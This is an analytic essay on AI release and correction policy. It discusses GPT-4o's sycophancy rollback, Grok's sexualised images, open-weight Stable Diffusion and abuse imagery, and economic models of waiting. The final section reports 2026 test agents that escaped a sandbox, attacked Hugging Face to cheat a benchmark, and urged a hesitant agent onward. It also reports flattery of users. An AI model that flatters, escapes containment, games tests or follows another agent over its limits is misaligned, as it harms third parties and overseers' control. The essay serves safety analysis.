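expected harm = failure rate × daily use × days until correction

If a chatbot handles 500 million messages a day and fails on one in 100,000, it fails 5,000 times a day. That adds up to 20,000 failures if the company corrects the fault in four days, and 450,000 if nobody notices it for ninety days.

Halving the delay therefore does as much good as halving the failure rate. Shortening the delay may also be more practical for a fault this rare, since a tester who ran 10,000 conversations before release would have only about a one-in-ten chance of seeing it.

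The formula also gives a deadline, which is the number of failures people would tolerate divided by the number that occur each day. If the failures are bad recipes, 450,000 might be bearable, and the company has three months. If they are tenfold overdoses and the limit is 500, the company has 2.4 hours. A company that needs two days to notice a fault can't meet the 2.4-hour deadline, so it has to prevent the fault or start with far fewer users.

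Staged release makes the deadline easier to meet. If the company admits only enough users to send 1% of those messages, the fault occurs 50 times a day and the company has ten days to correct it. But fewer people can report it. At one report per 1,000 failures, the first would take about 20 days to arrive, after the deadline has passed. A small release is therefore safer only if the company monitors it more closely than it would a large one.

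The formula treats every failure as equally bad and daily use as steady, but both assumptions can be wrong. When harm builds slowly, the ninetieth evening of use may do more damage than the first. When people want the harmful output, as many of Grok's users did, the number of failures can rise sharply as soon as word spreads.

### The GPT-4o rollback

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose its April 2025 update. Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users got, and kept a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tested these on some of its users, who preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to prolong conversations and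 too extravagant in its praise of users.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes that as "the wrong call". OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), although its own guidelines for the model discouraged it and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

OpenAI traced the fault to several changes that had each looked good alone. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and together the changes weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. The process resembles Brusseau's example of the sumo wrestlers, in which users' choices shape the next version of a model, but here use helped cause the fault as well as reveal it.

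OpenAI corrected the update quickly. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One jokingly asked it about opening a soggy cereal café, and it replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the update was a mistake. Late that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

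OpenAI had advantages in correcting the flattery that it wouldn't have with most faults. The flattery was so common that nobody needed to search for it, and so silly that people enjoyed posting examples. The company also ran the model on its own servers and had the previous version ready to restore.

A less obvious fault lasted much longer. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. The company kept that version because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Since March, Altman and other leaders had also been getting strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of distress.

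Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Such reports can't show how many of these people would have fallen ill anyway. In August OpenAI replaced the default model with GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford found it better at recognising mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

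OpenAI corrected the embarrassing fault in five days but took more than four months to correct the dangerous one. Ninety days is a plausible figure for the calculation.

Afterwards, OpenAI mostly strengthened its checks before release. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat problems of personality and honesty as reasons to block a launch, and give more weight to testers' doubts. It also admitted that its tests won't catch everything and that real use helps it find the subtler problems. Both lessons seem right, but OpenAI could have learned the need for stronger checks sooner from the testers who had already objected.

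### Grok's sexualised images

Grok has a public account on X, the social network that xAI owned. A user could ask the account to alter a photograph of a real woman so that she appeared in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly. These requests increased in late December 2025 and rose sharply on the 31st, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

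Estimates of how many images were sexualised differ because the researchers counted different things. Conger and her colleagues at the *New York Times* used two AI models to sort 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and cautiously estimated that there were 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also counted men and children, and estimated about 3 million from a random sample of 20,000 images. That sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which The Decoder reports the group scaled up to 23,338 across 4.6 million images. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, not counting any mistakes in classifying the images.

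Outsiders detected the problem almost immediately. On 2 January the French government accused Grok of generating "clearly illegal" material, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026). Three days later the research group AI Forensics published measurements from more than 20,000 images in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

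X first restricted image-making through the Grok account on 8 January, limiting it to users who paid for certain features. The *Times* estimated that Grok had been posting an average of 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. At that rate, it would have posted about 1.2 million in the six days after the French complaint. On 14 January X announced further restrictions meant to stop Grok undressing real people (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*).

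The new rule was better at blocking particular wordings than at stopping people from getting the images they wanted. Grok's public account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards. The restrictions also didn't cover Grok's app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. Nine reporters then tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), and it sometimes complied even when they told it that the person had not consented. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes still accessible on Grok's website, and that guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating openly.

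| | GPT-4o's flattery | Grok's sexualised images |
|---|---|---|
| Fault becomes widespread | 24–25 April 2025 | 31 December 2025 |
| First restriction | 27 April: new instructions to the model | 8 January 2026: paying users only |
| Wider correction | 28–29 April: full rollback | 14 January: no revealing images of real people from the public account |
| What remained | The restored version also flattered people, until a new default model in August | Reporters still obtained such images in February; *Wired* found dozens online in June |

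The first restriction took three days in the flattery case and eight in the image case, a smaller difference than the results would suggest. Eight days would have been a respectable time for fixing flattery, but it was far too slow for a fault that produced 200,000 images a day. At that rate, X would have had about seven minutes to keep the total below 1,000. No correction after release is that fast, so only a safeguard built in beforehand could have worked. X and xAI could have foreseen the problem, since OpenAI had been blocking many pornographic pictures in DALL-E 2 since 2022.

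Staffing may explain some of the delay. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle also found that none of X's three annual risk reports under European law assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. X had no commercial reason to hurry. Its head of product announced on 6 January that a surge of traffic had produced the highest engagement in the company's history. He didn't mention the images, and nobody has shown that traffic was why X waited.

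Outsiders could measure all this only because Grok posted the images publicly, which also increased the harm to the women in them. Nobody outside the company can count what people make in the app, so the drop in public images doesn't show how far the total fell. Even on X, outsiders depend on the company to allow their research. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, says X blocked his organisation's research into such images.

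Regulators have been much slower than the researchers. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened a case against X on 12 January. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open, without a finding, on 14 October.

### Iterative deployment and GPT-2

A few weeks before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI explained in *How we think about safety and alignment* why it releases systems in order to learn from them. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do mental work about as well as a person, to arrive in a single leap. In that case, it could prepare only by treating weak systems with more caution than they warranted. OpenAI says it now expects a series of systems, each more useful than the last, and that the way to make the next one safe is therefore to learn from the current one.

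On this view, each release helps the company learn about misuse, gives society time to adapt, and lets people enjoy the benefits sooner. If a company kept its work secret for five years, everyone would face five years of change at once. OpenAI concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". This argument depends on how much people learn from each release and how much harm they suffer while learning. Unlike Brusseau's case for acceleration, it doesn't rely on innovation being valuable in itself.

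OpenAI used GPT-2 as its example of the old attitude. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, had been closely involved in the GPT-2 decision and objected (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He said that nobody had based the decision on a belief in sudden leaps, and that OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, which it now calls iterative deployment.

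The dates support him. OpenAI published the smallest version of GPT-2 in February 2019, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Many academics had thought from the start that the company was exaggerating the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. They could take the lack of strong evidence of misuse as proof that they were right. But Brundage recalled that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution, and the slow release may have given people time to prepare. A staged release that goes well can't show which side was right, because nobody knows what would have happened after a sudden one.

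Brundage was more concerned with what the new version of the story would justify. He thought OpenAI was placing the burden of proof on anyone worried about a model, who would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger or the company would "just keep shipping". This is close to Brusseau's burden of restriction. OpenAI didn't respond to *Fortune*'s request for comment. But after the GPT-4o rollback, it promised to block launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when its user figures looked good. Under that rule, a tester's well-founded unease would have been enough to stop HH.

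### How large is a step?

Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told *Fortune* that iterative deployment works best when a company releases systems very often, with minor changes between them. He doubted that the changes between OpenAI's systems would always be that small.

The GPT-4o case shows the reason for his condition. If an update contains one small change and something goes wrong, engineers know where to look and can undo it with little loss. OpenAI had combined several changes, so it had to work out afterwards how they had interacted. It had expected the update to be fairly subtle, and it concluded that no launch is small. That rule is sensible for testers, but it poses a problem for a policy that relies on small steps.

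OpenAI has a partial answer in the forecasting method of Williams and colleagues, which uses experience with one model to predict the faults of the next. Releases have also come quickly, with only 75 days between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in autumn 2026. But even in a steady series, a model can reach an important new level of capability, as GPT-6 Astra did in cybersecurity. Experience with models that couldn't break into well-protected systems is a limited guide to one that can.

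The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, published *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which gives one author's views, not the institute's. The author points out that "continuous" progress need not be slow. OpenAI expects AI to begin transforming the world within a few years, and eventually to change it more than it has changed since the 1500s. A change of that size could arrive in many small steps and still leave hardly any time to learn from each.

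The essay's main argument concerns OpenAI's hope of using powerful AI to work out how to control even more powerful AI. An AI able to do that may also be able to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody knows how capable a system must be to do either, or whether the useful ability comes first. If OpenAI guesses wrong, the author writes, its "strategy is lethal". The speed of correction would then no longer matter, because nobody could try again after the first failure. The author therefore puts the burden of proof on the company that builds such a system.

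OpenAI partly answers this objection. It accepts that a model's risks may come to outweigh its benefits, in which case it might test the model in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release things the AI has made instead of the AI itself. This is a reasonable plan if the company recognises the danger in time. But it concedes much of the objection, because OpenAI would handle the worst risks by restricting release rather than by correcting problems afterwards. The two sides still disagree over whether anyone can recognise a dangerous system before release, and the evidence that models can detect when they are being tested makes the essay's pessimism harder to dismiss.

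By late 2026 OpenAI was combining iterative deployment with stricter checks before release. Before the GPT-4o affair, it had used its deception tests more to track progress than to block launches, but a poor result on an honesty test later helped stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In practice the company had moved some way towards its critics' position, though it still decided for itself which faults were bad enough to stop a release.

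### Does early release prepare society?

The claim that early release gives society time to adapt is plausible from everyday experience. People who have used a clumsy chatbot learn that it makes things up. Teachers change their exams, banks stop accepting a familiar voice on the phone as proof of identity, and legislators learn what questions to ask. When a stronger system arrives, they have already partly adapted.

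To test the claim, researchers would need to check whether exposure to the weak system reduced the harm from the strong one. Fake sexual images offer a rough test, because people have been able to make them with Stable Diffusion since August 2022. Officials did become faster to respond. Eshoo's letter came about a month after Stable Diffusion's release, while the French government objected to Grok's images within three days of the surge, though Grok's images were also much harder to miss. But a European ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect only in December 2026. More than three years of warnings had also not led xAI to build adequate safeguards, so the largest known surge of these images came after society was supposed to have had time to prepare.

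OpenAI's record with emotional dependence is similar. In 2020 its researchers were already worried about Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to give people artificial friends. Many users fell in love with these friends. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the underlying model and found that it sometimes gave disturbing answers to questions about suicide and eating disorders. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Early release had taught some people at OpenAI what could go wrong, but five years later the company still had no release test for sycophancy.

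People can also adapt in ways that make correction harder. When GPT-5 replaced the more flattering model, some users said that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. By mid-October Altman was ready to make ChatGPT friendlier again, saying OpenAI had been able to mitigate the serious mental health problems. The same month, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Collingridge thought that people's habits made a technology hard to change, and those habits took only months to form around ChatGPT.

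Researchers could run a proper experiment by giving a weak chatbot to people chosen at random, then testing whether they resist a stronger chatbot's errors and flattery better than newcomers do. OpenAI and MIT have already run a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. It found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this may be because unhappy people use chatbots more. If a year with a weak chatbot gave people no protection against a strong one, OpenAI would have to defend early release by what it learns and what users gain in the meantime.

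## Releases that cannot be undone and the value of waiting

OpenAI could roll back the flattering version of GPT-4o, but a developer that publishes a model's weights can't monitor, recall or patch other people's copies. It can still release an improved version, though someone who likes the fault has no reason to switch.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows how little control a developer has over a model once others have copies. In October 2022 Stability AI was holding the model back. Daniel Jeffries, then its chief information officer, wrote in a blog post that regulators and the public wanted the company to do more to stop people using the model to break the law or hurt others. But Runway, another company that had helped develop the model, had its own copy and published it that month. Runway removed the model from Hugging Face, the usual website for open models, in August 2024, but other people already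 had copies, and some of them posted it again.

### An awkward example for acceleration ethics

Brusseau links to Jeffries's post when he praises the prize for a deepfake detector. He doesn't mention that Jeffries was also explaining a delay.

His choice of Stable Diffusion causes a bigger problem for his theory, because it brings two of his five elements into conflict. Repair works best when one company controls every copy of the model, and decentralised governance in its most complete form leaves nobody with that control.

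Brusseau comes close to admitting this when he compares acceleration to surfing a big wave. He writes that "maybe it would have been better to not catch the wave", but that a surfer already on it can only go forward. This describes the situation after an irreversible release quite well, but it doesn't justify making one, because the surfer could have stayed on the beach. Brusseau also says that people will learn whether to slow down or speed up only "when it is too late". That was literally true of Stable Diffusion but an exaggeration for DALL-E 2, since OpenAI could have changed course on any day.

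He could keep most of his theory by limiting it to systems that their makers can still change, but he would then have to give up his first example.

### What followed Stable Diffusion

The gravest misuse of open image models is making sexual images of children. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) calls the arrival of these models in 2021 and 2022 a "significant step-change", because people without technical expertise could misuse them too.

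The best figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and works to get it taken offline. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that IWF analysts identified 6,310 criminal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

| Period | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 7,000 | 13 |
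| 2025 | About 4,500 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | Not in the latest figures |

The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a total of 15,036 images and videos for 2024 and 2025, of which 8,029 date from 2025, leaving 7,007 for 2024. Still images fell by about a third in 2025, so the headlines compare 2026 with an unusually low year. Even so, 2026 is on course to pass 2024 easily. The fall may only reflect offenders' move to video, as IWF analysts believe.

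There is good evidence that open models play a large part. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026), open-source systems "remain the tool of choice" for people who make this material, because they can run them at home, where no company checks the requests. On some dark-web forums, members warn one another that hosted services such as xAI's Grok Imagine might keep records that identify them, and some forums ban anyone who tries to use such services. On one forum in December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 adapted models, some of which reproduced the likenesses of children the analysts knew to be victims.

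But nobody can work out from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) figures how many of the images came from open models, let alone from Stable Diffusion. The totals depend on where analysts look and what the public reports. They leave out whatever people keep on their own computers or exchange through encrypted messages, which the IWF thinks is a substantial share. Some files record which software made them, but people can remove that information. The IWF says only that new open video models "may also have contributed" to the rise in videos in 2025.

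Reports from children are harder still to attribute. In the first half of 2026, a British service that helps under-18s get sexual pictures of themselves removed received 420 reports of images that the children believed were fakes, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) notes that these include pictures made with ordinary editing software.

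Hosted models can also do great damage. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about 23,000 sexualised images of children in less than two weeks, more than three times the number of still images the IWF found in six months. The two organisations used different definitions and methods, so the comparison is rough. The Grok case still shows that a company can fail to control a model it runs on its own servers, though xAI could at least restrict Grok once it decided to.

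### The case for publishing anyway

Supporters of open weights argue that far more people benefit from them than misuse them. Brusseau lists fashion designers, architects, chemists and "basement inventing" among the users and projects that Stability AI welcomed while OpenAI was still admitting selected users. Open weights also protect privacy. For example, a hospital may want to run a model on its own machines so that no patient's records leave the building. But people who misuse a model also want to keep the developer from seeing what they do, and it is hard to see how a developer could give this privacy to the hospital and withhold it from them after publishing a file that anybody can download.

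Outside scrutiny is a stronger argument. Salman and colleagues could build PhotoGuard, the MIT program that tries to protect photographs from AI editing, because they could study Stable Diffusion's inner workings. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 3,000 suspected images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public collection of links to billions of pictures. Outside checks confirmed about 1,000 of them. Developers had used parts of the collection to train Stable Diffusion. Nobody outside OpenAI could have searched DALL-E 2's training data for such images.

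However, Thiel's discovery depended on open data rather than open weights, and came more than a year after the release. LAION withdrew the dataset, cleaned it and published a new version, but models already trained on the old one stayed in circulation.

Researchers could also do much of this work with special access to a hosted model, which the developer can later revoke. But the developer decides who gets access, and it may refuse the people most likely to embarrass it.

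The most promising reply comes from research on safeguards that developers build in before publication. It is harder to restore knowledge that a model never learned than to remove a filter attached to it. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from language models' training data, then tried to put the knowledge back by training the finished models on such texts. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this extra training on 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). That was more than ten times better than earlier methods, and the models did as well as before on unrelated tasks. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so the method protects better against users who lack that information than against those who have it.

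Something similar seems to have happened with pictures. TechInformed's *Internet set to become awash with AI generated child abuse images*, which covers an earlier IWF report, describes offenders complaining on the dark web that the latest Stable Diffusion was harder to use for sexual images. These complaints are pretty good evidence that the safeguard had some effect. But offenders could go back to the old version, and according to the IWF report, developers could do little in practice to prevent misuse.

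Before publishing, a developer has to build this kind of safeguard and then test whether people can undo it. Anyone who defends open weights with this reply therefore accepts that a model must pass a check before release.

Casper had already criticised the Stable Diffusion release in 2022, when he, Christoffersen and Yew, all researchers at MIT, argued that OpenAI shared the blame because its paper on DALL-E 2 had shown other companies that such a model was possible and roughly how to build one. An open copy appeared less than five months after that paper. Any argument for waiting is weaker if a rival is about to publish an equivalent model, because one company's restraint then achieves little. Casper and his co-authors accepted that somebody would probably have built such a generator eventually, but argued that a delay still gives lawmakers and safety researchers time to catch up.

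### A choice over two periods

To see how much that time is worth, suppose a developer has a system that is good with probability 0.8 and bad with probability 0.2, and nobody yet knows which. In each of two periods, a good system gives society a benefit of 10 and a bad one does harm of 30, in the same arbitrary units.

If the developer releases the system now, the expected result in the first period is

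0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

Suppose a period of use reveals whether a system is good or bad, and the developer can then withdraw a bad one. Only a good system stays in use, so the second period has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. Adding the 2 expected from the first period gives a total of 10. If the developer instead spends the first period on a test that reveals the same thing, it gains nothing in that period and expects 8 in the next, so releasing now is better.

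Suppose instead that the developer can't withdraw the system. A bad system keeps doing harm, so each period is worth 2 and releasing now yields 4. Waiting for the test still yields 8, so waiting is much better.

Finally, suppose the developer learns nothing by waiting, perhaps because nobody runs a test or because the fault appears only in wide use. The developer then releases the system later anyway and gets one period worth 2, so releasing now is again the better choice, even if the release cannot be undone.

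| Decision | Developer can withdraw the system | Developer can't withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | 4 |
| Wait for a test that reveals the truth, then release only a good system | 8 | 8 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then release | 2 | 2 |

The right decision depends on whether anyone can undo the release and on where the knowledge comes from. A general preference for caution or for speed would lead to the wrong decision in at least one of these cases.

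The result also depends on the chance that the system is bad. If the developer can withdraw the system, releasing now beats waiting for the test as long as that chance is below one in four. If it can't, the chance has to be below one in seven. The 20% in the example lies between these limits, so the developer should release now only if it can withdraw the system. At 10% it should release now either way, and at 30% it should wait for the test either way.

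A real test won't reveal the whole truth, but it doesn't have to. Suppose it catches a share *s* of bad systems and never rejects a good one. Waiting for it is then worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × (1 − *s*) × 30 = 2 + 6*s*

This is more than 4 whenever *s* is above one-third. So even a test that misses more than half of the bad systems can be worth waiting for before a release that nobody can undo.

A developer who wants to publish weights can also host the model for a period first. If the hosted version gives people the same benefits and use reveals the truth, the developer gets 2 in the first period and 8 in the second, the same total of 10 as with a system it can withdraw. But people can't retrain a hosted model or strip out its safeguards, so a hosted trial will miss some of the worst things they will do with the weights. The developer has to look for those itself by attacking its own model as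 a malicious user would.

### Option value

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the value of waiting before developing a natural area, such as a redwood forest that a company wants to log. They assumed that nobody could reverse the development, that people would later know more about its costs and benefits, and that the planner was not averse to risk. They found that a planner who simply compares average benefits will develop too much, because logging the forest now removes the option of preserving it after learning more.

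The example has the same structure. A developer that compares averages expects 4 from releasing an irreversible system now and 2 from releasing it later, so it releases the system now. This comparison omits the chance to learn that the system is bad and never release it, which is worth 0.2 × 30 = 6. Adding that to the 2 gives the 8 in the table. Arrow and Fisher called this extra amount quasi-option value. In the same year, the French economist Claude Henry published much the same result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* and called it the irreversibility effect.

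This is a better basis for precaution than fear of the unknown. The planner in these models waits because she expects to learn something and wants to be able to use it.

Arrow and Fisher's case for precaution depends on the planner learning more as time passes, even if nobody cuts down a tree. Myrick Freeman pointed out in 1984, in *The Quasi-Option Value of Irreversible Development*, that if people can learn only by developing, the value of information may favour development instead. Two recent papers on AI disagree because they differ on whether waiting brings information.

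### Two models of how fast to adopt AI

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy with many sectors, all using an old technology. A new one lets output grow faster, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it won't be able to switch back. Their example is schools, which may be unable to give up chatbots even after learning that chatbots harm students. This kind of irreversibility is wider than that of open weights, because it also applies to products like ChatGPT that the developer could in principle switch off.

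In the model, people learn simply by waiting, because each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one. This learning is slow. If the chance starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming arrives at a rate of 10% a year, the chance is still about 8% after ten years without one.

Society should adopt the technology in a sector when

benefit today > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × (all later losses from being stuck with it)

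Here *μ* is the current belief that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the rate at which it would arrive, and *η* is the probability that the sector can't switch back. Irreversibility is the only reason for delay in this model. If every sector could switch back at once, *η* and the right-hand side would both be zero, and society should adopt the technology as soon as it was more productive than the old one.

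Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should begin slowly, in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and speed up once people are fairly sure that none is coming. Companies will move too fast if they don't pay for all the harm they cause. A separate tax for each sector could correct this. Where that isn't practical, a regulator can help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

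Acemoglu and Lensman's oddest result is that a technology that improves faster should, after a certain point, spread more slowly. They assume that damage grows in proportion to what the technology can do, so faster improvement also makes a disaster worse. When output is growing quickly, most of the benefit also lies far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices little of it. In the extreme case, adoption nearly stops. I would treat this more as a warning about strong assumptions than as advice. They assume that a disaster does at least as much damage as the technology's whole output, and they say that readers should interpret their conclusions with caution.

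In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes that people discover a technology's harms only by using it, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. Acemoglu and Lensman instead assume that learning goes on whether or not anybody uses the technology, which Gans calls "lab learning". In Gans's model, if a third of the economy adopts a harmful system, there is a one-in-three chance that anyone discovers the harm in time for the next period.

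The best argument for acceleration in the economic literature is that, when adoption can be reversed, a loss now can be worth accepting for what a planner will learn. With the numbers from the two-period example and no discount for the future, she should adopt fully if the chance of a bad system is below 40%. At 30%, she expects to lose 2 in the first period and gain 7 in the second.

If she can't reverse adoption, Gans's model recommends something in between. At the original 20%, the planner does best by releasing the system to two-thirds of its possible users, which is worth about 4.7. Releasing it to everyone is worth 4, and holding it back for a period is worth 2. The partial release may reveal a harm in time to spare the remaining third. (Gans's January 2024 draft contains slips of algebra that would change the 40% to 67% and the two-thirds to five-sixths. The lower figures follow from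 the payoffs he defines.)

Even an irreversible release can be worth making early if people can learn about the system's effects only by using it. A partial release requires somebody to limit who gets the system. A school board can do that by giving a chatbot to only some schools, but a developer that publishes a model's weights can't, because anyone who downloads them can pass them on.

Which kind of learning applies depends on the case. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology before it is widely used. That was true of fake pornography in 2022. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI had already removed offensive pictures from DALL-E 2's training data and filtered users' requests before Stable Diffusion came out. ChatGPT's flattery fits Gans's model better, at least in part. Gans adds that if a government delays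 a technology in order to learn about it, somebody has to make sure the learning takes place, which supporters of a pause sometimes forget.

### Wildavsky and learning from mistakes

The classic defence of learning through use is *Searching for Safety* (1988), by the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. He argued that the same things usually bring both danger and safety. A jogger is more likely to have a heart attack while running but less likely to have one over the whole year, so a rule that forbade the dangerous half-hour would make him less safe. Wildavsky thought most technologies were like this, and that nobody could separate their good effects from their bad ones by thinking about them in advance.

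He opposed a policy he called trial without error, under which nobody may try anything until they can guarantee that it will do no harm. Such a policy prevents some injuries, but it also stops people from discovering safer ways of doing things, and those losses are hard to see. He preferred resilience, the capacity to recover from whatever goes wrong, to anticipation, which means spending resources to prevent particular dangers that may never arrive. Societies get resilience from wealth, varied institutions and general knowledge, all of which grow when people are free to experiment.

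Wildavsky is persuasive about small and varied risks. His approach works less well when one error can do enormous damage or go unnoticed for years, or when the people who suffer, like the children in the IWF's files, did not choose the experiment.

Trial and error also requires people to stop making an error once they have found it, and open weights make that difficult. After Stable Diffusion, developers learned to clean their training data, which improved later models, but nobody could fix the copies of Stable Diffusion that people had already downloaded.

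Resilience to abuse imagery depends on hotlines, police and the companies that run websites, and AI makes their work harder. IWF analysts can sometimes tell that a picture is artificial only because they recognise the child and know that the scene never happened. An officer who doesn't recognise the child may spend days looking for the victim of an assault that didn't take place.

Wildavsky accepted anticipation where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. By that test, Stability AI should have done more before publishing, because it expected sexual misuse and could see how OpenAI was preventing it.

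### What waiting costs

Someone loses out from every delay, even a sensible one. In the two-period example, waiting is right when nobody can undo the release, because one time in five it prevents a loss of 60. The other four times, the system will turn out to have been good, people will have lost a benefit of 10, and critics will say, correctly, that the caution was unnecessary. A regulator who judges a policy of waiting by how often it proves necessary will abandon it too soon.

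Delaying an AI system can do harm as irreversible as releasing one, as breast cancer screening shows. In a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening or to screening in which AI helped the radiologists. Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that doctors found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. In a country that screens a million women a year, delaying AI by a year would mean that doctors found about 1,400 cancers later or not at all. Some would never have caused trouble, but others would have killed.

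A person harmed by a delayed release will probably never know it, whereas the victim of a bad release often knows exactly what happened. Regulators therefore hear more from people harmed by releases than from people harmed by delays, and have a reason to be too cautious. Companies have the opposite bias, because they earn money from a release and seldom pay for all the harm it causes.

The Swedish researchers could learn while protecting patients because they used the system on half the women, kept radiologists in charge, and could have switched it off. Publishing a model's weights doesn't allow that compromise, so the benefits lost by waiting have to be weighed against the harm from a mistake that may last for decades.

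For Stable Diffusion, the wait might have been short. Stability AI published version 2.0, with most sexual images removed from its training data, on 24 November 2022, about three months after the original. Perhaps it would have taken longer without the public outcry, though DALL-E 2 had already shown that removing such images was possible. Designers and artists were using image generators for work, so Casper and colleagues were unfair to doubt that these tools had any fundamental benefit beyond entertainment. Waiting would have deprived those users of a very useful tool for three months, and some would have disliked the cleaned version, which many users found worse at drawing people. Those losses are real, but they seem small compared with releasing a model that nobody could take back and that offenders could still use years later.

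## Harm that occurs before any release

A release gate protects people only if a system does them little harm before release. Brusseau's case for acceleration makes the same assumption, since he expects users to find a tool's faults and engineers to fix them while it is in use. In 2022 neither side had much reason to doubt it, because DALL-E 2 couldn't affect anyone until somebody typed a request. But in 2026 AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests, and OpenAI had never intended to release the model behind the worst of the break-ins.

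### The incidents of summer 2026

In May and June OpenAI was training several research models for internal use only. In July it gave one of them and GPT-5.6 Sol a very hard hacking test on machines that were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got online, shared what they learned with one another, and began breaking into Hugging Face, the website for open models, on 11 July. They ran code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data.

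The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Many agents already had the answer the grading software would accept but wrongly believed it wasn't enough, so they kept attacking Hugging Face, which didn't raise their scores. Some agents refused to take part. One agent hesitated because it had no permission to attack a real company, but carried on when another told it to go ahead.

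Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI got its own security alert three days later, linked it to the attack on 20 July and disclosed the link the next day. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents had also got into a system belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and into a user's account at another service.

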